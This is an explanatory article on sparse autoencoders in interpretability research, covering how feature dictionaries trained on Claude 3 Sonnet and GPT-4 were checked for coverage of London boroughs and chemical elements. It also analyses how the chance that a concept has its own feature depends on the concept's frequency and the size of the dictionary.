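# Testing whether feature dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 cover known concepts

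## Sparse dictionaries and the question of coverage

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few simpler parts, called features. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer how trained networks compute their outputs. It reached commercial models in 2024, when Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) and OpenAI trained its own on GPT-4. Both companies then checked whether concepts people can already name, such as the element lithium, had features of their own. Newer models have since replaced both systems, but no one yet knows how many concepts a language model represents, or what share of them any autoencoder has found.

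### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, or long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

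There is no reason to expect any single number in a residual stream activation to stand for anything, because one could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Other parts of the network have natural units, the neurons, but these are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

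The usual solution is to assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single number in the activation. In a famous early example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the space had one direction for royalty and another for gender. Under this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

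A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but language models have information about more things than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that models have information about people with quite modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. They explain this by superposition, in which the network uses directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

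They showed this happening in very small networks. One network had to store five properties of its input, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, training gave the two most important properties a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). A network can tolerate that noise, or filter it out, as long as few properties are present at once. These results do not establish whether large language models work this way. Templeton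 and colleagues thought the theory useful but not yet well tested, and considered it quite plausible that some concepts occupy curved or many-dimensional regions rather than single directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, finding a model's concepts means recovering a very long list of strengths from a much shorter list of numbers. This is impossible in general but possible when almost all the strengths are zero, a case studied in the field of compressed sensing. Solving the problem exactly is still computationally intractable, so a sparse autoencoder approximates the solution with relatively little computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to more powerful methods partly because it can handle huge datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot use.

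The first of its two layers, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature *i* from the model's activation **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a constant vector **b**:

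$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number of features *F* is the dictionary size, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise a loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that grows with feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero. Each activation is multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

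To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has four dimensions and its activation on the last word of "Never puncture a battery that contains lithium" is (3.2, 3.2, 4.1, 1.2). The dictionary has five features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, every offset is −0.2, and **b** is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Product with **x** | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
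| Chemical elements | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 | 3 |
| Batteries | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.2 | 5 |
| Instructions | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Football | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recipes | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | −0.96 | 0 |

Three features are active, and the reconstruction is three times the first direction plus five times the second plus the third. This gives (3, 3, 4, 1), which has a squared error of 0.13 from the true activation. With λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.9, so the loss is 1.03. The offset has removed the faint spurious signal for football, but it has also made each active feature slightly too weak. Real autoencoders with an L1 penalty have the same fault, known as shrinkage. The dictionary has no feature for lithium, so the active features represent the word as a chemical element in an instruction about batteries, yet the reconstruction is still very accurate.

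### The three Claude dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the alternatives, so training takes less compute, and because it adds together contributions that the model may have spread over several earlier layers. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The text used to train the dictionaries resembled the model's own training text but contained no conversations in chat format. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

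| Dictionary size | Dead features | Alive features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

A feature is dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be unexplained, and these figures cover only one layer of the model.

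### Why a missing feature matters

Much of the interest in complete dictionaries comes from AI safety. Finding one feature related to deception is not very surprising, as Templeton and colleagues point out, because a wide range of training text includes countless stories about liars and traitors. A developer who wants assurance needs to establish that nothing in the model does a certain harmful thing, and that claim has to cover everything in the model. Elhage and colleagues described a full enumeration of features as a "universal quantifier", the "for all" of logic, over the basic units of a network's computation. They hoped it would also expose "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described the ambition as being able to claim that "a model will never lie", and called the idea vague and highly speculative. According to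 the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the wider field also aims to specify a network's computation completely.

One missing feature is enough to break such an argument. If the model has a direction for some dangerous property but the dictionary has no feature for it, an auditor can check every feature and still miss that property. Even with a complete dictionary, the auditor would have to work out how features combine. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contained. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few, and that finding all of them with their method would take far more computing power than training the model had.

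The training loss is nearly useless for finding gaps in coverage, because it can be low even when the dictionary lacks many rare concepts. In the earlier invented example, if the dictionary gained a feature pointing straight along the activation for lithium, that feature could replace three others, and the loss on that token would fall from 1.03 to about 0.62. But if such a token occurs once in a million, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0000004, which is too little to notice.

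A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran into a more general form of this difficulty when they looked for an equivalent of the test loss that guides most machine learning and found nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and its output, but this did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on inspecting features by hand, how often features were active, reconstruction error, and toy models built to have a known correct answer. Templeton and colleagues likewise called their loss "only a proxy".

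Later theoretical work has clarified the reasons without removing them. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that low reconstruction error does not guarantee that only one dictionary fits the data. Dictionary size does not indicate the number of concepts either, because the researcher chooses it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses, while the number of directions in the model is unknown.

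Researchers can measure coverage of concepts that people can list, such as the chemical elements or the London boroughs, by looking for a feature for each item. The share found is the dictionary's coverage of that list. OpenAI's researchers used a related method, 61 classification tasks with known labels. One missing borough proves that a dictionary is incomplete, but finding every borough proves nothing about concepts that are on no list, including those nobody has thought of.

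### Knowledge, directions and features

When a check finds no feature for a concept, the cause could lie in the model or in the dictionary. It helps to ask separately whether the model knows the concept, whether it represents the concept as a direction, and whether the dictionary has a feature for it.

Knowledge is the easiest to test, by asking the model questions. If a model correctly names all of a city's boroughs and describes their streets, it has that information somewhere in its weights.

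It is harder to establish whether the model holds the information as a direction. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. If the probe succeeds, some direction separates the cases. Olah warns that a probe can find a direction for a concept before the model has a detector for it. An image model may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it has a detector for dog heads, and a probe on the earlier layer will still find a "dog" direction by adding the parts together. A search can also fail because the network represents the information in different terms. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for a representation of black and white pieces and found nothing linear, but the network did use directions for "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". A network may also have no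 direction for a rare concept. In the small trained models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent properties tended to be better represented, and most properties were represented either almost fully or hardly at all.

A dictionary feature is also a separate thing, because the dictionary comes from a different training run with a different objective. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) observes that most sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that concepts and activations have a linear relation. A concept with a more complicated shape may therefore be split across many features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the concern that even a dictionary containing the right direction can fail in use, because its simple encoder may not assign the right activations. Bricken and colleagues noted that because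 an autoencoder is trained only on activations, it could in principle also learn a feature that reflects a pattern in the text but plays no part in what the model does. They tested for this by changing features and watching the model's output.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary trained on it had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model probably contained many more features than they had extracted. This inference depends on the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. A probe trained on the missing boroughs would have tested more directly whether the model has directions for them.

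## Looking up chemical elements and London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues asked how completely their dictionaries covered the concepts people can name, for example whether there was a feature for every major world city. Coverage is easiest to measure for closed lists, such as the 32 London boroughs or the 118 chemical elements. Famous people and ways of deceiving someone have no agreed total, which is needed to calculate the fraction covered.

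### From a name to a verdict

The researchers searched for each concept in three steps. They first gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so the whole name is first available at the last token.

They then kept the five features with the highest activations on that token and had Sonnet explain what each one responds to. In this technique, called automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a feature was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Sonnet had no special access to the features, even though they came from its own activations, and another capable model could have done the same job.

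Finally, a human rater read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically indicated the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the feature. One such explanation was presumably enough, since the results are counts of concepts that had a corresponding feature.

Templeton and colleagues use the Feynman prompt to show where they drew the line. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail because Feynman is only an example of the group, but it would just barely pass with "especially" in place of "such as". They add that most cases were much clearer. Still, both phrases could easily describe the same feature. A language model asked twice to explain a borderline feature might write "such as" one time and "especially" the next, which would change the verdict.

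The paper does not print the five explanations for any member of a list, but elsewhere it gives the five features from the largest dictionary that are most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The last column below shows the result of applying the rater's rule to them.

| Rank | What the feature responds to | Does it pick out the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | Yes |
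| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | No |
| 3 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Arguable |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages | No |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | No |

The verdict is easy here because the strongest feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the dictionary had lacked that feature, the rater would have had to decide whether the feature for "Golden Gate" phrases counts as a feature for the bridge, since the Golden Gate is also a strait and San Francisco has a Golden Gate Park.

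### What the search found

When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet about the London boroughs, it could name all of them and, for many, tens of individual streets. About 60% of the boroughs, or about 19 of the 32, had a feature in the largest dictionary. They do not say in the text which boroughs had features or give the borough figure for the two smaller dictionaries, but they report that coverage of concepts in general rose with dictionary size.

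Templeton and colleagues counted how often each chemical element appeared in a sample that stood in for the dictionaries' training text. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those with few or no mentions lacked one. The paper does not name any specific element as missing. The researchers found the same tendency for cities, animals and foods, and used it to estimate how common a concept must be before a dictionary of a given size is likely to include it.

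Templeton and colleagues published no such counts for the boroughs. Westminster surely appears in far more text than Havering, so the boroughs missing from the dictionary may be the ones people mention least, but the published results cannot confirm this. The researchers report asking Sonnet what it knew about the boroughs but not about the rarest elements, so only the borough result compares the model's knowledge with the dictionary's coverage.

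### How the search could miss a feature

The search can miss a feature that exists. Nearly 300 features may be active on an average token, but the rater sees only the top five, so a borough feature ranked sixth would be counted as missing.

How often this happened depends on which features were most active. When Templeton and colleagues looked for particular features elsewhere in their work, they found that the most active ones were often related to syntax, punctuation or specific words in the prompt. They therefore used sets of prompts, keeping only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and often removing those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. Their description of the list check mentions only one prompt per concept and no negative prompts.

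Another of their experiments suggests how far down the activation ranking a relevant feature can be. They gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it can correctly complete with "Sacramento". They switched off each active feature in turn to see how much the answer depended on it. In the smallest dictionary, features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that affected the answer most, but when features were ranked by activation across the prompt, the Lakers feature was 70th and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect on the output was about 0.12.

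The Kobe Bryant sentence is a harder case than the list check because it never mentions California or the Lakers. A prompt that ends with the name of a borough should activate any borough feature much more strongly. The Kobe Bryant example is therefore better evidence that activation strength is unreliable in general than that many borough features were overlooked.

The top-five cut-off might also affect the three dictionaries unequally, because larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrower ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If features for London, English place names and local government divided in the same way, a borough feature in the largest dictionary would be more likely to fall outside the top five, and the search would underestimate that dictionary's coverage the most. Repeating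 the search with the top ten or twenty features would test this, but Templeton and colleagues report results only for the top five.

The choice of token creates a separate problem, because some features are more active on the text after a name than on the name itself. The California feature in the Kobe Bryant experiment, for example, was most active on text following a mention of California. A prompt ending in "California" could therefore leave it outside the top five, even though the feature is about California.

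Multi-word names may be especially prone to this. Kingston upon Thames and Richmond upon Thames end in the name of a river, and Kensington and Chelsea ends in a name shared by a neighbourhood and a football club. Features for the river or the club might be more active on the last token than a feature for the borough. When Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency for elements, cities, animals and foods, they concentrated on concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously. But seven of the 32 boroughs have names of more than one word, and some of the others, such as Sutton and Brent, are also personal names.

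The model's explanation can also be too broad. If a feature responds specifically to Hounslow but the model describes it as "places in west London", the rule requires the rater to reject it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many features may represent something more specific than the example texts show. This could be a particular problem for rare concepts. If a sample of text mentions an element only a few times, the model may have few clear examples to work from and may well write "chemical elements" instead of the element's name. Rare concepts would then appear to be missing more often than they are, which would exaggerate the difference between common and rare elements.

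In a different experiment, Templeton and colleagues tested explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. Claude 3 Opus, another model in the same family, wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict how active the feature would be on text the model had not yet seen. An explanation that is too vague leads to poor predictions. Templeton and colleagues do not report running this test on the features in the list check.

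These errors make the 60% figure uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the conclusion that the dictionary is incomplete. That conclusion would be wrong only if every one of the 13 or so missing boroughs had an overlooked feature. Even if all seven boroughs with longer names failed only because of the token on which their prompts ended, about six would still be missing.

### How the search could overstate coverage

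Other parts of the procedure err in the opposite direction, including the rule that a feature need only respond to a subset of the concept. The rule makes sense when a large dictionary replaces one San Francisco feature with eleven narrower ones, since it would be odd to conclude that the dictionary no longer covers San Francisco. But taken literally, the rule also counts Camden as covered if the only relevant feature responds to Camden Market, and lithium as covered if the feature responds to lithium batteries but not to lithium as a psychiatric drug. A dictionary could therefore cover every item on a list by this standard and still miss large parts of individual items.

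A second weakness is that the search tests whether a feature is active on only one mention of a concept, in one short prompt. It does not test sensitivity, which is whether the feature is also active on other mentions. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring sensitivity for any feature, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. They did make one basic check, running the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. This result for a well-known landmark may not carry over to a borough or a rare metal, and the researchers left the matter to future work.

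Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the difficulty by not using a written explanation. They had language models generate new text with the same meaning as passages known to activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on the new text. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate. Human judges confirmed that in these cases the new text resembled the original passages, so the failures were due to the features rather than the generated text.

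Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of autoencoder they studied. If Anthropic's dictionaries did the same, the rise in coverage with size would partly be misleading. The largest dictionary would have features for more boroughs, but on average each feature would miss more of the passages about its borough. A list check cannot detect this, because a feature that responds to every mention of Hackney counts the same as one that responds to a tenth of them, provided the prompt is among that tenth.

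Features can also be active on text that doesn't fit their descriptions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (the text is unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (the description exactly fits the words on which the feature is active). The strongest activations matched the descriptions very well, and weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers had picked the four features because their meanings were straightforward, so these are favourable cases. A short explanation of a borough feature may describe only its strongest activations, so a rater would not learn from it that the feature also responds weakly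 to neighbouring boroughs.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested features in vision models without relying on explanations. They matched each feature to a concept that people had already labelled in images, then created pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute. If a feature stands for that attribute, its activation should change when the attribute changes. The same test could be run for boroughs by changing only "Camden" to "Hackney" in a passage. Klotz and colleagues found that increasing the number of features relative to the size of the model's activations can make this match worse, which agrees with the sensitivity results, although it comes from image models.

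The search shows only that a feature is active when the concept is present, not that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues tested whether Sonnet uses some features by artificially raising their activation. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They report no such experiments for the boroughs or elements. The 19 or so boroughs that passed have features that respond to their names, but there is no published evidence on whether Sonnet uses those features when it answers questions about London.

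### Who made the judgements

A "human rater" made the final decision on each concept, and the paper's author notes credit Hoagy Cunningham with running the analysis, including labelling the features. The paper does not report how many people took part, whether anyone repeated the judgements, how often two people would have agreed, or whether the rater knew which of the three dictionaries an explanation came from. One of the main findings is that larger dictionaries cover more concepts. A rater who expected that result might judge a borderline explanation more generously if they knew it came from the largest dictionary.

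Other groups were using more than one rater at the time. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors inspected 30 random features from each dictionary together. They expected that they would sometimes be too confident about a feature that responds to several unrelated things and sometimes miss the meaning of an abstract one. Because they worked together, their study could not measure agreement either. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a more careful, blinded study in which five people judged features from 81 autoencoders of three types in random order. For each feature, the raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. A "maybe" category in the list check would have shown how many boroughs were as borderline as the Feynman example.

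*From Input to Output* (2026) shows how much agreement one might expect between raters. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently judged interpretations of the same 40 features. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they rated the plausibility of interpretations on a five-point scale, 92.5% of their ratings were within one point of each other, and kappa was 0.841, using a version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. When they sorted each case into one of three categories, they agreed only 70% of the time, and kappa was 0.576.

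The list check also required choosing a category, in this case present or absent. The figures in *From Input to Output* do not transfer directly, because deciding whether an explanation names a particular borough is probably easier. But the borough list is so short that each borough accounts for about three percentage points of coverage. If a second rater had reversed four verdicts in the same direction, coverage would have been about 47% or 72% instead of about 60%.

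## Concept frequency and dictionary size in the Claude 3 Sonnet data

The 60% figure for the London boroughs comes from one list and one dictionary, so it gives little idea of what to expect from another list or a larger dictionary. To find a more general rule, Templeton and colleagues studied four kinds of concept in all three dictionaries. They could use how often a concept's name occurs in text and how many alive features a dictionary has to roughly predict whether the concept had its own feature.

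### Four lists of single words

The lists covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. Templeton and colleagues wanted concepts that had single, unambiguous names and varied widely in frequency. A list of only famous cities would have been uninformative, because every dictionary would probably have had a feature for every city.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured frequency by searching a sample of text resembling the dictionaries' training data for each name with a space on either side. The paper acknowledges that this gives false positives for the element lead, since the search also finds the verb. Gold, silver, iron, tin and mercury also have common uses outside chemistry. Choosing unambiguous words reduces the problem, but there are only 118 elements, so a list of at least 100 can leave out at most 18.

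A false positive makes a concept look more common than it is. If the dictionary has no feature for the metal lead, a seemingly common element will lack a feature, and the link between frequency and coverage will look weaker than it is. Ambiguous words also cause difficulty because some of the features active on them do not distinguish between their meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured this for words with two senses at five layers of a language model. Depending on the layer, between 18% and 33% of the features active on a word responded similarly to both senses. The share was about the same in a dictionary with 128,000 features as in one with 32,000. If "lead" behaves like these words, a larger dictionary would not necessarily help a rater find a feature specific to the metal.

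The search must also miss many genuine mentions. It skips "lithium" before a comma, full stop or hyphen, and it finds mentions in other languages only if the spelling is the same. These omissions matter less for comparing the dictionaries, because the same counts apply to all three. If the search missed half the mentions of every concept, each concept would be twice as common as it appeared, and the results for all three dictionaries would shift by the same amount.

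Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts in all four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods), and the frequency a concept needed to have a feature was roughly the same in each. This suggests that whether a concept has a feature depends much more on its frequency than on its subject matter, at least for concrete things with one-word names. The lists included no abstract concepts, such as irony or deception, whose frequency a search for a single word cannot measure.

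### A threshold near one mention per *N* tokens

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues then found the frequency above which a concept is more than 50% likely to have a feature. In all three dictionaries, this threshold was slightly lower than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of alive features. For example, a dictionary with a million alive features has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once in a million tokens.

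The table below applies this rule to the three dictionaries. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from the reported dictionary sizes and shares of dead features. The measured thresholds correspond to slightly rarer concepts than the estimates in the third column. The last column assumes 300 active features per token, the upper limit the researchers gave for the average.

| Dictionary size | Alive features (*N*) | Frequency of 1/*N* | Average activity of an alive feature |
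|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | one mention per 1.03 million tokens | once per 3,400 tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | one mention per 2.7 million tokens | once per 9,100 tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | one mention per 11.7 million tokens | once per 39,000 tokens |

Because most of the largest dictionary's features are dead, its threshold is only about 11 times lower than that of the smallest.

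The researchers also plotted the chance of having a feature against concept frequency for each of the three dictionaries. When they multiplied each dictionary's frequencies by its number of alive features, *N*, the three curves approximately overlapped.

For a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens, frequency times *N* is about 0.2 for the smallest dictionary, 0.5 for the middle one and 2.3 for the largest. On the common curve, the chance that a dictionary contains a concept reaches 50% when this product is slightly below 1. The concept is therefore probably missing from the smallest dictionary and probably present in the largest, while the middle one is less certain. The curve also implies that a concept occurring once in 500,000 tokens has about the same chance of being in the smallest dictionary as one occurring once in 5.7 million tokens has of being in the largest.

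The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises gradually from near 0 to near 1 as frequency increases on a logarithmic scale, so some concepts below the threshold have features and some above it do not. This spread may come partly from errors in counting names or judging explanations, and partly from real differences between equally common concepts.

Concepts at the threshold are mentioned much less often than most features are active. If 300 of the 11.7 million alive features in the largest dictionary are active on each token, the average feature is active about once in 39,000 tokens. A concept at the threshold is mentioned up to 300 times less often than that. A few very common features, such as those for punctuation and syntax, account for much of the activity, so the typical feature is active much less often than the average.

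### Zipf's law and the order of learning

Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result is connected to Zipf's law, under which the *r*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*r* times as common as the first. Many collections follow this pattern, including the words of a language. If concepts do too, the millionth most common concept would be a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth.

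The law leads to a threshold proportional to 1/*N* in a few steps. Suppose that the concept with rank *r* has frequency

$$p_r = \frac{C}{r}$$

where *C* is a constant. Suppose also that a dictionary with *N* alive features has one feature for each of the *N* most common concepts and none for the rest. The rarest concept it covers then has rank *N* and frequency *C*/*N*. Doubling the number of alive features halves this frequency. Multiplying it by *N* gives *C* whatever the size of the dictionary, which is why the rescaled curves would overlap.

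The argument explains why the threshold should be proportional to 1/*N*, but not why it should be close to 1/*N*, which requires *C* to be about 1. *C* can be estimated roughly from the number of features active per token, which equals the sum of all the features' frequencies. For 11.7 million features, the sum of 1/*r* is about 16.9. If 300 features are active per token, *C* is about 300/16.9, or 18. The threshold would then be one occurrence in about 660,000 tokens, about 18 times the measured frequency of roughly one in 11.7 million.

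This discrepancy may arise because the threshold is based on how often a name occurs, while the estimate is based on how often a feature is active. In the Sonnet dictionaries, for example, many features for countries were active on text describing a country as well as on its name. If a feature were active on about 18 tokens for every mention that the search counted, the two figures would agree. No one has published this ratio for the elements or cities, so the agreement between the threshold and 1/*N* could partly be a coincidence of how the researchers counted names. The estimate is also crude, because a strict Zipf's law with *C* at 18 would require the most common features to be active more than once per token, which is impossible.

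The argument also assumes that a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this from the training loss under simplified conditions. In their model, each concept is either present with a strength of 1 or absent. When a concept is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no feature for it. If the dictionary has one, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty λ remains. A feature for a concept with frequency *p* therefore reduces the average loss by *p*(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when a dictionary with *N* features uses them for the *N* most common concepts. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with the result from Sonnet.

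In this model, frequencies can fall faster than in Zipf's law, in proportion to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where a larger α makes rare concepts even rarer. The threshold then falls in proportion to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If α were 0.5, the threshold would have been about 39 times lower in the largest Sonnet dictionary than in the smallest, instead of about 11 times lower, and the rescaled curves would have been offset by a factor of more than three instead of overlapping. Within this model, the overlap of the Sonnet curves suggests that α is close to zero.

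The model ignores that some concepts produce larger activations than others, and failing to represent a large activation adds more to the reconstruction error. A rare concept with a strong effect on Sonnet's activations could therefore get a feature before a more common one with a weak effect. This would help to explain why the observed curve rises gradually, while the model predicts a sudden jump from no coverage to full coverage at rank *N*.

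A related explanation is that rarer features are learned more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that averaging over all inputs multiplies the update to a feature's direction by ρ, the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. For the same error, a feature ten times rarer than another therefore receives updates a tenth of the size, so it needs more training to reach the same accuracy.

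If the limit is the number of features, training a dictionary of the same size on more text would not add rare concepts. If the limit is the speed of learning, more text or a better training method would help. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposes a method that cancels the factor of ρ. If such methods work on large language models, a dictionary with enough features might learn concepts well below the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured.

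### When features accumulate on common concepts

The assumption of one feature per concept is the weakest part of the Zipf argument. San Francisco has one feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary and eleven in the largest, and the number of alive features also rose about elevenfold. San Francisco cannot be typical, because if every concept had gained features at that rate, the additional features would all have gone to concepts the smallest dictionary already covered, and coverage would not have risen as it did. But the example shows how a dictionary can grow without reaching rarer concepts.

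Michaud and colleagues study this problem for concepts that occupy a curved or many-dimensional region, which they call feature manifolds. They trained small autoencoders to reconstruct points on a simple example, a circle in two dimensions. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens of features. If a concept of this kind is very common, adding another feature for it might reduce the average loss more than adding a feature for a rare concept that the dictionary lacks.

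Whether this happens on a large scale depends on how quickly the loss for a single manifold falls as it gains features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss with $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the dictionary covers grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, features accumulate on the common manifolds, and the fraction of features that represent distinct concepts shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In a simulation with one such manifold, which was also the most common concept, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

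The paper does not establish which case applies to real language models, because the true frequencies of concepts and the shapes of the manifolds are unknown. In its experiments with autoencoders trained on manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the features did not pile up. The paper calls this arguably its most important observation, since the problem may be minor if real manifolds have that form.

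The Sonnet curves also cannot show whether a dictionary has one feature for each concept or devotes most of its features to a few common manifolds. In the second, piled-up case, the equations give a threshold that falls in proportion to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, which is almost the same as 1/*N* if β is close to zero. One would also expect a threshold that falls as 1/*N* from a dictionary with one feature for each concept in a Zipf distribution. Telling the two cases apart would require counting how many distinct concepts the alive features represent.

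### Concepts that occur once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues used the 1/*N* relation to estimate how large a dictionary must be to cover rarer concepts. They expect that finding a feature that uniquely represents a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would require on the order of a billion alive features, about 85 times as many as their largest dictionary has. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the new dictionary would need about 2.9 billion features in total.

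They also considered how much training text such a dictionary would need. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. For illustration, if it took 1,000 examples, learning a concept that occurs once in 11.7 million tokens would take 11.7 billion tokens, and one that occurs once in a billion would take a trillion.

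The computation needed for training grows faster than either the number of features or the amount of text, because it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With 85 times as many features and 85 times as much text, training would take about 7,000 times as much computation. The forum post *domain specific saes* cites the estimate of a billion features to argue that trying to find every feature in a model is extremely expensive. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah raised the possibility that features rarer than some level are effectively impossible to find without a major advance in method.

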